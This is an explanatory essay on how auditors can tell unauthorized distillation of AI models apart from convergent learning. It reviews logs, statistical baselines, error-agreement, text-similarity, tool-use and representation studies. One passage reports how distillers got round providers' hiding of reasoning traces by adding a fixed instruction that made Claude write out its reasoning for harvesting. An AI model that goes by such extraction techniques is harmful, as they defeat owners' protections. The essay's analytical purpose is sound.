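# Telling Unauthorized Distillation Apart from Convergent Learning in AI Models

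## What the auditor is asked to decide

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Convergent learning, in which separately trained models arrive at similar behaviour or internal representations without one learning from the other, can look much the same from outside. The difference became a public dispute in 2026. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports that US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a press release, China's Ministry of Commerce denies that Chinese companies have distilled American models and calls distillation widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, available through CSET, a Georgetown University research centre).

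Suppose a user gives the same physics problem to two language models from different companies, and both reply with the same five steps in nearly the same words, including the same mistake in the fourth. One developer may have trained its model on the other model's answers, or both models may have learned from the same textbook. An auditor has to decide between such explanations. The auditor might be an outside researcher or an employee of the company that owns the teacher, the model whose answers may have been copied. The auditor examines the suspect model, whose origin is in question, and usually sees only a small part of how its developer made it.

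### How distillation works

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard distillation procedure. A developer starts with a base model that has already learned language from a large body of text. The developer sends prompts to the teacher model and stores each prompt *x* with the teacher's output *y*, then fine-tunes the base model on these pairs. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that together with its architecture determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to each *y* when given the matching *x*.

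The outputs may be final answers alone, but developers especially value the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer. Nathan Lambert, writing as natolambert in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, considers outputs without these traces very hard to train on, and puts a typical fine-tuning set at around a million prompts. Because the traces are useful for training, some providers hide or summarise them, and distillers look for ways round the restriction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that added a fixed instruction to every request. The instruction made Claude, Anthropic's model, write its reasoning between text tags before the answer, and the operators then converted the transcripts into fine-tuning data.

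"Distillation" had a narrower meaning in the work of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities, where a student of text learns only from the answer that the teacher gave. A network computes a raw score zᵢ for each possible answer i and converts the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

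Here T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher T flattens the distribution, making very small probabilities large enough to learn from. A network that recognises a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", so a student that matches both numbers learns something about which things resemble each other. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 when it also learned to match a larger network, which itself made 67. Another student never saw a 3 during training but still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after the researchers corrected its bias against that answer.

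For a language model, the possible answers are tokens, the words and word fragments it produces one at a time, and a written reply records only the tokens it chose. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, concludes that nobody can carry out the 2015 method through a commercial interface, because these interfaces do not expose the necessary information. Some return probabilities for some tokens, but not the whole distribution. The accusations of 2026 therefore concern training on text. Text is also easy to separate from its source, because people can post it, sell it or run it through another model, and the auditor has to consider each of these possible histories.

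### Seven explanations for one resemblance

The innocent explanation for the shared mistake is that both models were trained independently on similar data. Developers use many of the same web pages, books and code, and answers to a problem with a standard solution tend to be similar. Even a shared mistake is weak evidence of distillation if it comes from a page that both companies collected.

A model can also pick up the teacher's text from the public web. In a supplement to its *Nature* paper, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said it had trained its base model, V3, only on plain web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers also told the paper's referees that R1, the reasoning model they built on V3, did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning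 examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Under the bare definition, learning from such pages is still distillation, even though the developer neither queried the teacher nor singled it out. A test could therefore correctly detect exposure to OpenAI's text, and an accuser could still draw the wrong conclusion from the result.

Two models may resemble each other because both were trained on a third model's outputs. Rawat and colleagues describe the lineages of modern language models as deeply entangled, and warn that the candidate teachers in an audit may have learned from each other. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives an example of one model learning from another. The American company Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company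 Moonshot, to start fine-tuning its model Inkling. If Kimi K2.5 had picked up habits from a closed American model, Inkling could show them too, even if Thinking Machines had never queried that American model.

An accuser usually has direct distillation in mind, in which the developer queries the teacher and trains on its outputs. A more careful developer rewrites the text before training, to clean or disguise it. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, tested the effect of rewriting with small models. Their measure of resemblance to the teacher fell when students learned from the teacher's own paraphrases, and fell further when a different model paraphrased the text, but their test still flagged all of these students.

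Copied weights would produce an even closer match. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the weights of a leading model at probably several terabytes, a file that is hard but possible to steal. The thief would have the whole model at once and could modify it freely, whereas distillation only lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building a model. Stealing weights means getting hold of a protected file, while a distiller misuses a service that the owner sells, so an auditor who confuses the two will send investigators to the wrong place.

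The answers may also have come from a model other than the suspect. Anthropic reported that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. An auditor whose test questions were forwarded this way would have been comparing Claude with itself, so a match would not have been evidence about Kimi's weights. Anthropic says that Moonshot also saved some of the forwarded exchanges and trained on material from them, so forwarding and training could both explain matches in the same company's case.

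### Permission

Unauthorized distillation is distillation that the teacher's owner has forbidden, usually in its terms of service. Distillation also has accepted uses. Google distils its own large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash series, and academics distil commercial models for research. Toner notes that people in the field largely regard the academic use as legitimate as long as the result does not compete with the teacher's owner. The same prompts, answers and training run would produce the same weights with or without permission, so no test of a model can reveal whether its developer had it. The auditor has to learn that from contracts, licences and account records.

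Companies' terminology can obscure this. Anthropic defines "illicit distillation" as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them without authorization. A start-up that openly trained a rival model on a few thousand answers, in breach of the terms of service, would not meet that definition. Enforcement has also been uneven. Terms of service have for years barred training competing models on outputs, but Interconnects reported no known action against any of the smaller developers who did it.

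### Three claims that accusers merge

An accusation of distillation usually contains three claims: that a company queried the teacher, that it trained the student on the answers, and that this training explains what the student can do. Each claim needs different evidence, and any of them can be false even if another is true.

Provider logs can be strong evidence of who asked a model what. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. The company based this on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. But such logs don't record what happens to an answer after it leaves the provider's servers, and a company may query a rival's model to test it, to grade its own model's work or to write code.

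Deciding whether the company trained on the answers requires evidence about the student. Logs can show that it probably did, since a prompt written to extract reasoning traces has few uses besides training, but the answers may have gone into an abandoned experiment. A developer can also train on a teacher's text without ever having queried the teacher. Anthropic says, for example, that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors. The teacher's owner may not know whether its outputs were used. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

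The claim about ability is the hardest to establish, and informed people disagree about it. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the accused companies' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September it added that, in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than those companies had collected. Interconnects analyzed the February figures and found the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek negligible. It estimated that the much larger numbers for Moonshot and MiniMax might come to 150–400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning set of Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build. That much text could make a real difference. But volume is a crude measure, because researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs.

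Lambert also argues that fine-tuning on a teacher's text is an early stage, after which the developer needs a long period of reinforcement learning, in which the student improves by practising tasks and receiving scores for its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly concludes that text from frontier models is a very good way to get reasoning started but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Toner thought it unlikely that distillation was the primary factor, and added that public information did not show how large its role was. That caution seems right, because settling the matter would require training the student again without the disputed data, which only its developer can do.

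### What the auditor has to work with

How much an auditor can determine depends on their access. Black-box access means the auditor can query a model but not see its weights, and it may or may not include token probabilities.

| Material | What the auditor can do with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Compare wording, mistakes and habits across many prompts | The service may be forwarding requests to another model |
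| Token probabilities | Measure how strongly the suspect expects the teacher's exact words | Many commercial interfaces withhold them |
| Weights | Run the suspect privately, and compare its numbers with another model's | Developers of closed models do not release them |
| Training records | Check what a model learned from, and in what order | Developers rarely share them |
| Provider logs | See which accounts sent which prompts, and when | They show querying and not training |

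The suspect's own training records would come closest to a direct answer, but its developer has strong reasons to keep them private. Stanford CRFM scored DeepSeek zero on disclosure of how it acquired its data. The accuser's records can also help. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses a developer's record of its training data to test whether another model is independent of the developer's own. Because developers may not want to give an outside auditor the whole record, the paper proposes disclosing part of it, such as the order in which the model was trained on Wikipedia articles.

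### The statistical terms

Whatever the material, the auditor needs to measure how surprising a resemblance is. Auditors usually do this by stating a null hypothesis, which is the innocent explanation that the test tries to reject. Here, that explanation is usually independent training. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The false positive rate is the share of innocent models that the test flags.

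In a small example, Chen and Du trained 50 comparison models without any access to the teacher and scored each on how closely it predicted the teacher's reasoning. An auditor scores the suspect the same way and counts the comparison models that do at least as well. If there are k of them, the p-value is (1 + k)/51. If four match or beat the suspect, the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10, and the resemblance is not unusual. If none do, it is 1/51, or about 0.02, which is the lowest possible value with 50 comparison models, however close the resemblance. Reaching 0.001 would require 999 comparison models.

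If the auditor flags only suspects that outscore all 50, the false positive rate is also about 2%, so the auditor would flag about ten of 500 innocent models. The chance that a suspect is innocent also depends on how common distillation is among the models under audit, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean that this chance is 2%.

The calculation's reliability also depends on the comparison models. Chen and Du's 50 models learned from reference answers to the same questions. A suspect model might outscore all 50 without any direct distillation if its developer had collected web pages full of the teacher's text or had used a third model with the same ancestry. The auditor would then correctly reject the null hypothesis, with a p-value of 0.02, but the accusation of distillation would be false.

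## How similar the answers of independently trained models already are

An auditor who takes independent training as the null hypothesis needs to know how similar independently trained models are. If unconnected models often make the same mistakes, a shared mistake is weak evidence that one model learned from the other. Researchers have found a lot of similarity in multiple-choice tests, forecasts and open-ended writing, although some of their baselines overstated it.

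### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so their agreement on questions they both get wrong is more informative. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both models were wrong, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, most questions have ten options and random choice would give 12.7% agreement. Pairs of the 349 models tested there agreed 42.3% of the time on average, and every pair was above the random rate.

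Kim and colleagues also used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most. On Helm, coming from the same company adds 0.022 to a pair's expected agreement of 0.602. Accuracy has a much larger effect. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, expected agreement rises by 0.135, to about 0.74. Of that rise, 0.055 and 0.054 come from each model's own accuracy, and 0.026 is an extra effect of both being accurate. On the Hugging Face data, common origin matters more. Sharing a company and a base architecture adds 0.142, while the same rise in accuracy adds 0.050. But the models in distillation disputes are mostly strong ones from different companies, and the Helm result suggests that such models will share many errors anyway.

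However, random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each. When two models that err independently are both wrong, they will choose the same option with probability 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54%, which is not far below the 60% on Helm. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise agreement, since two models that both gave the right answer would count as sharing an error. An auditor therefore learns more by comparing a suspect pair with other pairs of equally accurate models than by comparing it with chance.

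Two models in the Helm data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, stand out even by that standard. They were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The figure was only 97% for two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. Parallel training seems a poor explanation for such a close match, but the answers alone can't show whether the cause was a shared base model, copied outputs or something else, such as an error in the leaderboard's data.

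An auditor can also compare models' errors on forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had already resolved. A model's error on a question is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Some questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so Spiro removed those on which all three models were both extremely confident and correct. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

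Spiro compares these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, taken from earlier research, and concludes that the three models act like "a single oracle with noise". The arithmetic does not support so strong a conclusion. Both errors subtract the same outcome, which pushes the correlation up even when the forecasts have nothing in common. Imagine two forecasters who choose their probabilities independently and know nothing about the outcomes. If half the questions resolve yes, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and if each forecaster's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, they have a variance of 0.04. The correlation between the two sets of errors is then

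0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

which is higher than any of the three that Spiro measured. Better evidence of a common tendency is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### Open-ended answers

A multiple-choice question leaves little room for individuality, so one might expect models to differ more when they write freely. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models, using settings that allow plenty of random variation. They compared the answers with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists u and v is

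cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

Answers to the same request from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers drawn at random from the whole collection. Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". These two models had an average similarity of 0.81, but they are a poor example of independence, since DeepSeek has acknowledged that V3's web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Yet DeepSeek-V3 was slightly more similar, at 0.82, to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

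Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are too easy a baseline. An advertisement for phone cases and an explanation of atmospheric oxygen share neither topic nor format, so almost any two answers to the same request would look similar by comparison. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the original answers of 43 of the models and looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72 when they were identified by clustering the embeddings and 0.70 when they were identified by having Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer.

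This matters to an auditor because a similarity of 0.7 between two models may mean only that both answered the question. Jiang and colleagues treated 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs also exceeded it. Schaeffer and colleagues still found an effect, since 61% of the pairs in the original study were above 0.8, two to three times the share of different-idea pairs. But the 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model. Between different models, the lowest average similarity is 0.71, which is about the same as for the different-idea pairs.

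In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time from all 25 models formed two groups, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this by labelling 2,150 answers from the original study's models, they found that 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving. The models converge on one idea rather than two, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models are unusually uniform or are repeating a common human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from paid participants but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

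*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw et al., 2026) compares models' answers with human answers from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. The study used 390 OpenAssistant prompts in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, and had 23 openly available models answer each prompt 50 times. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from two different people, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.857 between two answers from the same model. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than the human answers. All eight exceptions involved one of two very small models whose text often broke down outside English. Basque was the only language in which the human answers were more alike than the models' answers.

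So models' answers resemble each other more than people's do, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs suggested. Even the gap of 0.093 may be partly due to length, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues checked for this by cutting answers to 500 characters, and the gap hardly changed, but they ran that check only on repeated answers from one model.

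### Why models converge

The simplest cause is that developers train on shared web pages, from which a model can learn human habits without seeing another model's text. Spiro offers some evidence for this. Before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, human forecasters on Metaculus already overestimated and underestimated the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. The figure covers only five topics, so it is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with the models picking up biases that people already had.

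Synthetic data, meaning text written by models to train other models, may also contribute to the similarity, since two companies can fine-tune on the same public set of a third model's answers. Jiang and colleagues mention contamination from synthetic data and data pipelines shared across regions as possible reasons for their results. They say they could not establish the cause because the developers keep their training details private.

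After learning from text, most chatbots go through preference training. People compare or rate answers, the developer trains a reward model to predict their judgments, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each of a set of answers. The reward models' scores matched the human ratings less well when people on average considered several answers about equally good. A chatbot trained on such scores may learn to give one of many good answers more often than the others. If several developers' reward models arbitrarily score the same answer higher, their chatbots will drift towards it. Nobody has yet measured how much of the observed convergence this explains.

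More capable models also seem to converge more. Davey and colleagues found that models were more uniform, relative to people, in the languages they translated well, consistent with the Helm finding that more accurate models share more errors. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern continues, auditors of the much stronger models of late 2026 should expect more similarity than the published averages suggest.

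None of these studies cleanly measures independence, because they used existing models, some of which may have learned from others. The measured baseline could therefore be too high, which would make an auditor who relied on it too slow to suspect distillation. An auditor can still use the baseline to judge whether a pair is unusual among models on the market, but not to estimate how similar two models with no common ancestry would be. Such pairs may hardly exist any more.

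### What distillation adds to similarity of text

To isolate the effect of distillation, a researcher has to measure the same student before and after training. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, did this with two teacher-student pairs. The Qwen teacher had 3 billion weights and its student 0.5 billion, while the Llama teacher had 3 billion and its student 1 billion. Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 4,000 prompts, and Hasan compared the student's and teacher's answers to 1,000 new prompts. After training, the average cosine similarity between their answers had risen from 0.788 to 0.862 for the Qwen pair and from 0.814 to 0.874 for the Llama pair.

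The increase is real but small compared with the similarity that existed before distillation. Each student belonged to its teacher's family, so the "before" scores already include any similarity that came from the developer's shared data and methods. An auditor who saw only the final 0.862 could not tell that distillation had added the last 0.074. The auditor also could not identify a model as a student by comparing 0.862 with the 0.71 to 0.82 in the Hivemind study, because the prompts and the relationship between the models are different.

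Hasan also asked how easily a judge could tell teacher and student apart. The judge, a Llama model, saw two answers to the same prompt, one from each Qwen model, and had to pick the teacher's. Hasan counted only the cases in which it made the same choice after the answers swapped places, and defined its advantage as

advantage = |accuracy − ½|

so that guessing gives 0 and perfect identification gives 0.5. The judge was right 65.8% of the time before distillation and 58.1% afterwards, which means that its advantage fell from 0.158 to 0.081. Classifiers trained for the same task also became less accurate on average, and one of them fell to 49.9% on the Llama pair, no better than a coin toss. The differences that the judge could still find were mostly in style and formatting, in answers to garbled or reworded prompts, and in technical subjects.

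A low advantage would be evidence of distillation only if unrelated models were easier to tell apart, and Hasan's experiment included no unrelated pair for comparison. Similarity scores of this kind have also performed poorly compared with tests designed to detect distillation.

### Habits in the use of tools

Models that work as agents can be compared by their actions as well as their wording. An agent handling a customer's request can call software tools to look up an account, check an order or issue a refund, and it can often do the job in several ways. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the steps a task requires from the optional steps a model tends to take. They ran 18 models from eight providers on simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, and compared each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode.

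The first measure, Response Pattern Similarity, compares the language two agents use. A judging model sorts each agent's messages into stages, such as checking the customer's identity or reporting a result, then compares the agents stage by stage and scores their similarity from 1 to 5. The scores are somewhat subjective. A second judging model gave the same score in 46% of cases and came within one point in 94%.

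The second measure, Action Graph Similarity, concerns what the agents do. For each task *t*, Yang and colleagues take the tools used by every model *M* that succeeded, and treat those as mandatory:

mandatory(*t*) = ⋂ Tools(*M*, *t*)

A tool is optional if some successful models used it and others did not. For example, every agent has to call the cancellation tool to cancel a flight, but only some look up the reservation first. The optional-tool score is the share of optional tools on which two models make the same choice, averaged over tasks. If a task has four optional tools, and two models both use one, both skip two and differ on the last, they score 3/4 for that task.

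Action Graph Similarity is the average of the optional-tool score and two others. One compares how often the agents check data before and after changing it, and how often they retry a tool after an error. The other compares how much they use one tool's result as input to another. The optional-tool score excludes mandatory tools. When they were included, the score rose by an average of 12 percentage points for models from other companies.

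Among models from other companies, Moonshot's Kimi K2, in its reasoning mode, was closest to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an Action Graph Similarity of 82.7%. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 scored 83.0% and GPT-5 scored 76.1%. In one exchange of goods, both Kimi and Claude first tried to find the customer by email address, an unnecessary step that GPT-5 skipped. Both also often began messages with "Excellent!" or "Perfect!". Yang and colleagues regard this as a sign that Kimi inherited Claude's habits.

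The scores are weaker evidence for that reading than they appear. To illustrate common origin, Yang and colleagues report that pairs of models from the same family score 5.9 points higher than pairs from different families. That figure comes from only three pairs: two Claude models scored 87.2%, two DeepSeek models scored 86.7%, and DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81.1%. Changing only the randomness of Kimi's output moved its similarity to Claude by 5.3 points, so the 5.9-point gap could easily shrink or grow with more pairs.

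All eight models in Yang and colleagues' comparison were closer to Claude than to GPT-5, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yang and colleagues point out that Kimi was closer to Claude by 5.8 points, but DeepSeek R1 was closer by 7.7 points, and it came out months before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it could not have learned from it. R1 might have learned from an earlier Claude, but it is at least as plausible that GPT-5 behaves unusually, which would make most models look closer to Claude.

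The instructions given to agents can affect how similarly they behave more than the agents' origins do. In a small trial on 14 tasks, Yang and colleagues moved GPT-5 and Claude from a plain set-up to OpenHands, a program that runs agents with instructions to combine actions and use tools efficiently. Their agreement on optional tools rose from 0.21 to 0.76. An auditor who compares two companies' agents inside their own products may therefore be measuring the effects of the surrounding software.

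### A distillation with a known teacher

The most informative part of the study is an experiment in which Yang and colleagues knew which model the student had learned from. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completing airline and shopping tasks. They then measured the student's similarity to Claude and to DeepSeek R1, which had supplied none of the training data. A useful test should show that fine-tuning made the student more similar to Claude but not to R1.

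| Measure | To Claude, before | To Claude, after | To R1, before | To R1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Graph Similarity | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Its optional-tool score | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Its score for reusing results | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Response Pattern Similarity (1–5) | 2.03 | 3.39 | 2.00 | 2.81 |
| General graph comparison | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

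Action Graph Similarity passed the test: the student's similarity to Claude, its actual teacher, rose by 0.13, while its similarity to R1 fell by 0.05. Language similarity and a general measure of similarity between tool-call graphs rose for both models, probably because the student had become better at the tasks and competent agents have a lot in common. An auditor who had measured only language similarity to R1 would have seen a large increase and might have named R1 as the teacher by mistake.

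Before any distillation, the student was closer to R1 than to Claude by 0.05, a difference that did not indicate which model's records it would later be trained on. Even after training on Claude's records, it scored 0.72, below the 0.76 that GPT-5 received in the main comparison. The two sets of tasks were not identical, and a small model may score low because it handles the tasks badly. Still, a threshold low enough to catch this student would also have flagged GPT-5. The distillation was detectable from the change between the student's two measurements, but not from its final score alone.

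That makes the student's earlier version valuable, but auditors of commercial models often can't get it. The experiment is also a single training run with one student, one teacher and one control, and the student was trained on the same kind of task it was later tested on. It shows that the measure can detect a direction of change under favourable conditions, but it doesn't provide a false positive rate for models that different companies have trained on millions of examples from many sources.

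### When a model gives another model's name

A model's output sometimes identifies it as a rival company's product. This is weaker evidence of distillation than it seems, because a model cannot inspect its own origin. It produces a name because its training made that name likely or because its instructions contain it. Developers of chat products usually put the name in the system prompt, a hidden text that precedes the user's message. Without that text, the name depends on the training data, and many web pages contain a chatbot introducing itself as a well-known company's product.

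In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a thread on a Google developer forum, one user writes that it is very common for open models asked directly to claim they come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, though the same models answer correctly in their own company's chat service. The thread began with a model listed as Claude Opus in Google's coding tool Antigravity, which gave its name as Claude Sonnet 4, with an exact internal version number. Another participant thought the tool was either supplying the wrong label or sending requests to the wrong model. Distillation would be an odd explanation, since both models belong to Anthropic, but a wrong label could just as easily have named another company's product.

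In June 2026, some users cited the same kind of evidence to accuse an American company, Anthropic, of distilling Alibaba's models. Users had reported that Claude Opus 4.8 said it was Qwen when asked in Chinese what model it was. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* reports that some users got Qwen, some DeepSeek and some Claude, and that one got the correct name by asking in English. The article suggests that the training data included Chinese web pages containing Qwen's output, and argues that a real trace of distillation would probably fail in the same way every time.

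The suggestion about web pages is reasonable, but the argument from consistency is unreliable. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a name learned from a teacher might appear in only a fraction of replies. A developer might also correct the name in English and overlook Chinese. The variety of names is more helpful, because a large collection of Chinese web text would explain why the model called itself both Qwen and DeepSeek, while a single teacher called Qwen would explain only the first name. Distillation is still possible, because a developer can train on the outputs of several models.

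Users have also seen Kimi K3 call itself Claude, and an auditor should apply the same standard to both cases. The auditor needs to know how much more often a model gives a teacher's name if it has learned from that teacher than if it has not. If 30% of distilled models name their teacher on a fixed test and 10% of other models name the same company by accident, then that answer triples the odds of distillation, which is useful evidence but far from proof. Nobody has established the real percentages for current models, and the accidental rate will be higher for a famous chatbot than for an obscure one.

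The absence of a rival's name is also weak evidence that a model was not distilled, because a developer who wants to hide distillation can delete every mention of the teacher from the training data with a simple text search. An auditor could learn more by running the model without a system prompt, asking the question many times in several languages, and reporting how often each name appears. If the weights are available, running them privately also removes the risk that a service is forwarding the question to another model. The auditor could then ask the same questions of an earlier version of the suspect, and of unrelated models of about the same age, to see whether the rival's name is specific to the suspect or has become common in everyone's data.

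## What similar internal representations do and do not show

An auditor who can run both models privately can compare their internal states as well as their answers. When a language model processes a text, each layer converts it into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the layer's representation of the text, and passes that list to the next layer. Independently trained models also organise texts in similar ways, though researchers still disagree about how similar they are. A match between how a suspect's layers and the alleged teacher's organise texts may therefore not be more telling than a shared phrase or mistake.

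Comparing internal representations requires the weights of both models. If the teacher is closed, usually only its owner can make the comparison, and only when the suspect's weights are public.

### How to compare two representations

Researchers compare two models' internal representations by giving both models the same texts and checking whether texts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. An auditor can't compare the representations number by number, because the fiftieth number in one model has no particular connection to the fiftieth in another, and the lists of numbers may have different lengths.

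Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of texts. For each model, the auditor subtracts the average representation from each text's representation, then takes the inner product of the results for texts i and j, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. This gives a table of similarities, K, for the first model and another, L, for the second. The score is

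CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

which is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1, and it reaches 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. CKA is a global measure, since distant pairs of texts count as well as close ones.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure. For each text i, the auditor finds its k closest texts in model A, N_A(i), and in model B, N_B(i), and averages the share that the two sets have in common:

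overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Imagine two tiny models that represent each of five words by a single number. Model A puts cat at 1, dog at 2, wolf at 4, car at 8 and bus at 9. Model B puts cat at 10, wolf at 14, dog at 30, car at 40 and bus at 60. With k = 2, the neighbours are:

| Word | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog, wolf | wolf, dog | 1 |
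| dog | cat, wolf | car, wolf | ½ |
| wolf | dog, cat | cat, dog | 1 |
| car | bus, wolf | dog, bus | ½ |
| bus | car, wolf | car, dog | ½ |

The overlap is 3.5/5, or 0.7, but two unrelated models would average 0.5. Each word has four possible neighbours and model B picks two of them, so any neighbour that model A picks has a 2/4 chance of being one of B's. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items and k is the number of neighbours picked for each. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 texts, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so an overlap of 0.7 would be far above chance.

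### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The term "convergent learning" comes from Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image-recognition networks with the same design and the same images but different random starting weights. Each network classified just under 59% of the test images correctly. For each unit in one network, Li and colleagues looked for the unit in another network whose activity was most correlated with it across the images. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The networks had learned a common core of features, but each had also learned some that the others lacked, even though their design and training images were identical.

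*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as neural networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different designs and learn from different kinds of data. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

Huh and colleagues also compared language models with image models. They gave the image models pictures from Wikipedia, gave the language models the captions, and measured how much each picture's nearest neighbours in an image model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The match was closer for better language models. Distillation cannot easily explain this, because the image models produce no text that a language model could learn from.

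Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for a model that has to perform many tasks than for a model that performs one. A larger model is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the range further. They add that AI researchers' shared habits and hardware may push models toward similar representations.

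For an idealised world, they support the hypothesis with mathematics. Some models learn by distinguishing things that occur together from things that do not. With enough data, the inner product of such a model's representations of a and b approaches

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

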